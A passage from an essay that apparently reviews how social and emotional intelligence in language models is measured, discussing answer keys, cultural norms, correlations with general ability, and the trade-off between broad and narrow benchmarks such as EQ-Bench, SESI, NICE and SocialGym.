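Paech wrote the answer key himself, so this is scoring by a single expert. The table adds two invented keys. One is the average answer of a crowd, and the other comes from Brandon, imagined as a real person who later admits that the remark hurt. The three models are also invented, although model B's ratings match a worked example in the paper.

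| | Offended | Empathetic | Confident | Dismissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paech's key | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Crowd's key | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Brandon's key | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Model B | 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Model C | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Under Paech's key, for example, model B scores 10 − (2 + 0 + 0.5 + 1.5) = 6.

| | Paech's key | Crowd's key | Brandon's key |
|---|---|---|---|
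| Model A | 10 | 4 | −2 |
| Model B | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Model C | 0 | 6 | 8 |

Each answer key produces a different winner. Paech avoided using a crowd because its average answer may not reward unusual insight. But he accepts that his own key is similarly limited by his own insight, and that the questions have no objectively correct answers. Brandon's key is the closest to the facts about Brandon, but he is a character in a dialogue written by GPT-4, so no one can check the key with a real person.

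The earlier test SECEU uses almost the same format as EQ-Bench, with an answer key based on average human answers. For nine models that took both tests, the correlation between the published scores is below .3. Curie, an early OpenAI model, scored slightly above the human average on SECEU and close to random on EQ-Bench. The answer keys may not be the main reason for the disagreement, because SECEU also describes its scenes without dialogue and requires ratings that add up to 10, which weak models find hard. Still, two tests of emotional understanding with such similar questions should agree much more closely.

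The people whose judgments set the right answer can also be an unusual group. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent*, built a test called SESI from popular posts on Reddit's relationships forum. They treated the five most popular replies to each post as the best guide to the right answer. In one post, a roommate's boyfriend has been staying for over a month, is rude, and goes through the poster's belongings. The correct answer is to check the lease, involve the landlord if necessary and consider a lock for the bedroom door. This advice is reasonable, but it was chosen by people who don't have to live with the roommate afterwards, and plenty of people would talk to her first.

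One remedy is to keep raters' disagreement instead of reducing it to a majority vote. Mathur and colleagues point to several methods, including models that learn how answers are distributed and models that estimate how individual raters tend to judge. Suppose ten people read "Fine. Do what you want." Six think the writer is hurt, three angry, and one indifferent. A majority key records only "hurt", while a distribution records .6, .3 and .1. Measured against that distribution, a model that gives "hurt" a probability of 100 percent has a total error of .4 + .3 + .1 = .8, and one that gives the three readings 60, 30 and 10 percent has no error. A majority key would mark both models correct, but the second is more likely to ask the user a question before giving advice.

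Mathur and colleagues also suggest labels in ordinary language, such as "hurt, and trying not to show it". These can express much more than a number, but someone has to decide whether two descriptions mean the same thing, which is the answer-key problem again. A distribution records only what observers believe, so it cannot show whether the six or the three were right about the writer. When the writer is a real person, the best key would include both the spread of observers' answers and the writer's own answer.

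### Norms that differ by place and year

People from different countries sometimes draw different conclusions from the same remark. If someone says they didn't leave a tip, an American will probably infer that the service was bad, while a listener from a country where people seldom tip may infer nothing. In 2023, Jing Huang and Diyi Yang built a test around such differences by having people in the United States and India label the same pairs of sentences. They treated disagreement between the two groups as information about culture rather than error.

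Li and colleagues included this test in their study of three models from 2023. On their 100-point measure, GPT-4 scored 65.0, the average crowdworker 52.1, Llama 2 41.7 and Claude 2 33.3. GPT-4 scored 95.0 on plain requests, so culture was one of its weaker areas. The human average is again a poor standard, because a crowdworker who knows one of the two countries well may know little about the other.

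Newer models still show no clear advantage over people on cultural questions. In *NICE*, Qi and colleagues asked five models from 2026 and a group of people 12 questions about sociocultural knowledge. The models averaged 67.2 percent and the people 71.4 percent. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.0 percent, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58.3 percent. With only 12 questions, each question is worth more than eight percentage points, so the difference between models and people could easily be chance.

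All the scenarios in *NICE* were set in Chinese contexts, and all the human participants were native speakers of Chinese. GPT-5.5's score is therefore evidence about how well it knows certain Chinese customs, but not about whether it would give different advice to a user in Lagos. A model that gave everybody the same answer could still do well. To test whether a model adapts its advice, researchers would have to ask the same questions about several countries, with a separate answer key for each.

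Social norms also change. Many people who once phoned their friends without warning now message first, which might count as oddly formal on a test from 1995. Weis and Süß recommend updating social tests as life changes, and Xu and colleagues designed SESI so that researchers can automatically generate new questions from recent Reddit posts.

However, updating a test makes it hard to compare scores across years. If a model's score falls from 55 to 50 percent between editions, the model may have become worse, or the new posts may be harder. Examiners often handle this by repeating some old questions in each new edition, but in a social test those questions are the most likely to be out of date and to be in a model's training data.

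A definition can avoid much of the ambiguity by naming a place and a time. For example, "acting well by the standards of Chinese graduates in 2026" is fairly precise, and a company building a product for Chinese graduates could use it. But it is far from a complete definition of social intelligence, and nobody could write enough of these definitions to cover everyone who uses a popular chatbot.

### Whether social scores differ from general scores

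Psychologists have argued for a century about whether social intelligence is separate from academic intelligence in people. Two early studies of language models reached opposite answers. Xu and colleagues tested 13 models on SESI and several academic benchmarks. They concluded that the two kinds of intelligence are distinct, because the social scores correlated less with the academic scores than the academic scores did with each other. Paech, however, found a correlation of .97 between scores on EQ-Bench and MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam on school and professional subjects.

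Paech considered the correlation of .97 a success because he wanted a quick test of a model's general capability, and he concluded that emotional understanding can stand in for broad intelligence. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, the same result means the test lacks discriminant validity. The two sets of scores share 94 percent of their variance, which leaves only 6 percent that a separate emotional ability could explain.

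The scores that the two papers publish make further comparisons possible. Except for the first, the correlations below are approximate calculations from those scores.

| Tests | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| EQ-Bench and MMLU | 16 models | .97 |
| EQ-Bench and MMLU | The 7 of these that scored 60 to 71 percent on MMLU | .56 |
| SESI and MMLU | 12 models | .53 |
| SESI and MMLU | The same, without "davinci" | .65 |
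| SESI and RACE, a reading comprehension test | 12 models | .73 |
| MMLU and RACE | The same 12 models | .74 |

The correlation depends heavily on which models are compared. The models Paech tested ranged from one that scored 27 percent on MMLU to GPT-4, which scored 86.4 percent. Almost any two tests will correlate across a group this varied, because the weakest models do badly on all of them. Likewise, height and vocabulary are closely related in a group that includes toddlers and adults, but hardly at all among adults. Among the seven models of similar general ability, the correlation falls from .97 to .56, although that is too few models for a precise figure.

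A single outlier can also change the correlation between SESI and MMLU. Leaving out davinci, an early GPT-3 model, raises it from .53 to .65. Davinci scored 0.4 percent on SESI, where guessing among the four options would give 25 percent. It probably failed to give answers in a usable form, which has little to do with understanding people. Academic scores can be unreliable too. Vicuna-33B got 24.7 percent on MMLU in Xu's study, about what guessing would give, but 59.2 percent in the figures Paech used.

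SESI correlates much less strongly with MMLU than EQ-Bench does. The tasks are a more likely reason than the range of models, which doesn't explain the gap because Xu's models also ranged from very weak to strong. SESI correlates with reading comprehension (.73) almost as strongly as MMLU does (.74), so by that comparison it looks about as academic as MMLU. Hunt's test overlapped similarly with verbal ability in 1928.

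SESI may also favor GPT-3.5 for a reason unrelated to social skill. Xu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to summarize the Reddit posts, write the correct answers from the replies, and write some of the wrong answers. GPT-3.5 then scored highest, with 55.2 percent to GPT-4's 54.4 percent, although GPT-4 did better on all the academic tests. If GPT-3.5 did better on SESI because the test used its own phrasing, social scores would look more independent of general ability than they are.

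In SocialGym, He and colleagues compared how the same ten models ranked in different kinds of game with how they ranked on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The rank correlation was .81 for hidden-role games such as Werewolf, .56 for simple strategic games such as Prisoner's Dilemma, and −.05 for economic games, which include bargaining and trading cards. A researcher could therefore conclude that social skill is mostly general ability or that the two are unrelated, depending on which games they used.

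A correlation near zero doesn't show that bargaining measures a separate social ability. GPT-5-mini accepted 81 percent of the offers that gave it less than half of what was being divided. This may reflect weak bargaining ability or training that encouraged it to agree.

The secret-keeping results are better evidence of separateness. He and colleagues measured how often models avoided revealing a secret word or location in two games. Across the ten models, these rates correlated .85 and .91 with scores on FANToM, the question set about who knows what in a conversation, but only .34 to .51 with scores on MMLU-Pro and a test of graduate-level science. Campbell and Fiske looked for this pattern. However, there were only ten models, most of them small, and keeping a secret is a narrow part of social intelligence.

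It is hard to show that a social benchmark measures a distinct ability, because models' scores on different benchmarks share a very strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 language models on ten standard benchmarks, in which one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance. Much of such a factor may reflect model size, so Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size affects abilities, and abilities affect scores with some error. It fitted results from a public leaderboard better than ordinary factor analysis did, and it removed the dominant factor.

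An invented example shows what difference this could make. Suppose a social test and MMLU correlate .90 across many models, and each correlates .93 with size. Among models of equal size, the expected correlation is

(.90 − .93 × .93) / (1 − .93²) = .26

When model size is taken into account, the shared variance drops from 81 percent to about 7 percent. A benchmark that looks like a copy of MMLU could therefore be measuring something quite different. Researchers can check this only for models whose size is public, which excludes most of the leading commercial ones.

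### What a human test measures in a machine

In 2025, Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models five tests of emotional intelligence designed for people. The models averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for the people in the tests' original studies. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing of models, reports that advanced models often match or beat the human average at recognizing and understanding emotions but lack deep reflection on emotional experience and motives.

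A model that outscores most people on a test of emotional intelligence doesn't necessarily have more of it than they do. Suppose a question asks what someone should do after a colleague takes credit for their work, and the best answer is to calm down first and then talk to the colleague in private. People who choose this answer have usually had to deal with their own anger, so the choice is at least weak evidence about how they behave. A model can choose it because many books and websites recommend it. Mayer and Salovey's definition of emotional intelligence includes monitoring one's own emotions, which the question doesn't test in a model.

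Two groups' scores on a test can be compared only if the test relates to the attribute it measures in the same way in both groups. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. For example, an English vocabulary test is a reasonable measure of verbal ability among native speakers, but among recent immigrants it partly measures how long they have lived in the country, so a low score means something different.

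Xu and colleagues found signs that social tests also work differently in models than in people. They instructed six models to act as either a highly agreeable person or a disagreeable one before answering SESI. All six scored three to six percentage points higher as the disagreeable person, although among people, they note, agreeableness tends to go with higher social intelligence. They attribute the higher scores to the disagreeable instruction counteracting the models' most common mistake, which was superficial friendliness, such as recommending tolerance however badly someone had behaved. Telling models to show high social intelligence lowered their scores.

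In these experiments, GPT-3.5 scored anywhere from 43.6 to 60.0 percent depending on the personality in its instructions, a wider range than the gap between many of the models. It is therefore unclear whether a score describes the model alone or the model with its instructions. A person's social intelligence doesn't change this much because of one sentence. A company's instructions to its chatbot could change the result as much as its choice of model, so a test result should specify both.

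The best remedy is to validate tests on machines from the beginning instead of relying on evidence from people. Kearns treats benchmark scores as imperfect signs of an ability and checks whether his estimates of the ability predict results on tasks he left out of the analysis. His estimates predicted those results more accurately than estimates from an existing method. For social intelligence, the most useful thing to predict would be how real conversations turn out.

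Many current tests would probably do badly at this. Huang and colleagues found that a model can reason well about a social situation and still reply badly, so a test of reasoning alone can overrate it.

### Breadth against precision

Weis and Süß observe that good measures are easier to find for narrow skills, such as reading nonverbal cues, than for broad ones, because it is clearer what a test-taker has to do. Li and colleagues suspect that no single static dataset can measure social intelligence as a whole, because much of it consists of adapting to other people as they respond.

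Qi and colleagues faced this choice when they built *NICE*. They mostly avoided real situations, because these tend to require several abilities at once, and a wrong answer doesn't show which ability is missing. Each of their questions targets a single ability. They acknowledge that the test therefore can't show how well a model combines abilities. For example, someone telling a friend that her business plan won't work has to judge how much the friend has staked on it, choose the words, and notice when the friend has stopped listening. A model could do each of these in a separate question and still handle the conversation badly.

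Researchers can respond by keeping one general definition, by reporting a profile of separate abilities, or by defining social intelligence anew for each use.

A general definition helps people see what they have left out. *The Social Gaze of LLMs* found that fewer than half of the systems it reviewed dealt with interaction, which it could report only because its definition included interaction. In *SocialArena*, Wang and colleagues similarly use a broad definition when they criticize existing tests for each covering only one or a few abilities. Researchers who had defined social intelligence as theory of mind would not have noticed these gaps. But a general definition is a poor basis for a single score, because someone has to weight the parts, and the studies of people give little reason to add them together.

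A profile of separate scores can show differences that a total hides. In SocialGym, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, came last overall but first in three of the games. GPT-5-mini was the best of the ten models at playing the loyal side in Resistance, a game about finding hidden saboteurs, but only average as a saboteur. In *NICE*, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had the highest overall scores but the lowest communication scores, while Claude Opus 4.7 was last overall and best on communication. A company choosing a chatbot for difficult conversations would want to know the communication scores as well as the totals.

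A profile divides the questions among many abilities, which leaves few for each and makes the scores less reliable. If a model would answer 75 percent of all possible questions correctly, its score on a random sample of *n* questions will typically be off by about √(.75 × .25 / *n*). This is 3.7 percentage points for all 137 questions in *NICE* and 12.5 points for the 12 questions on communication. *NICE* also has 34 specific abilities with about four questions each, for which the typical error is nearly 22 points. Claude correctly answered every question about conversations with several turns, and Qwen3.6-Plus answered none, but there were only a few such questions. A detailed profile needs a much longer test to be reliable.

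Definitions based on a specific use are the most likely to be precise. A tutor succeeds if the student can solve a similar problem alone next week, which may require refusing to give the answer to a student who begs for it. A counselor has to notice when someone is at risk and make it easier for them to talk, and may do so while saying very little. Once the use is clear, a test maker can identify the people whose views count, choose the norms that apply to them, and check the scores against what happens to them. This reduces most of the obstacles described above but doesn't remove any of them.

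The main objection to defining social intelligence separately for each use is that people don't keep to one use. A student working on fractions may tell the tutoring system that she can't concentrate because her father has moved out. A system that meets the definition for tutoring might return to the fractions, whereas a person would at least stop and ask how she is. Separate definitions also make it harder for researchers to learn from one another's results, and each definition needs its own expensive test.

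A definition by use is still the best of the three for deciding whether to release a system to users, with a short profile to show why the system succeeds or fails. A tutoring system's definition must then include recognizing when a conversation is no longer about fractions, an ability that a list based only on lessons would leave out.
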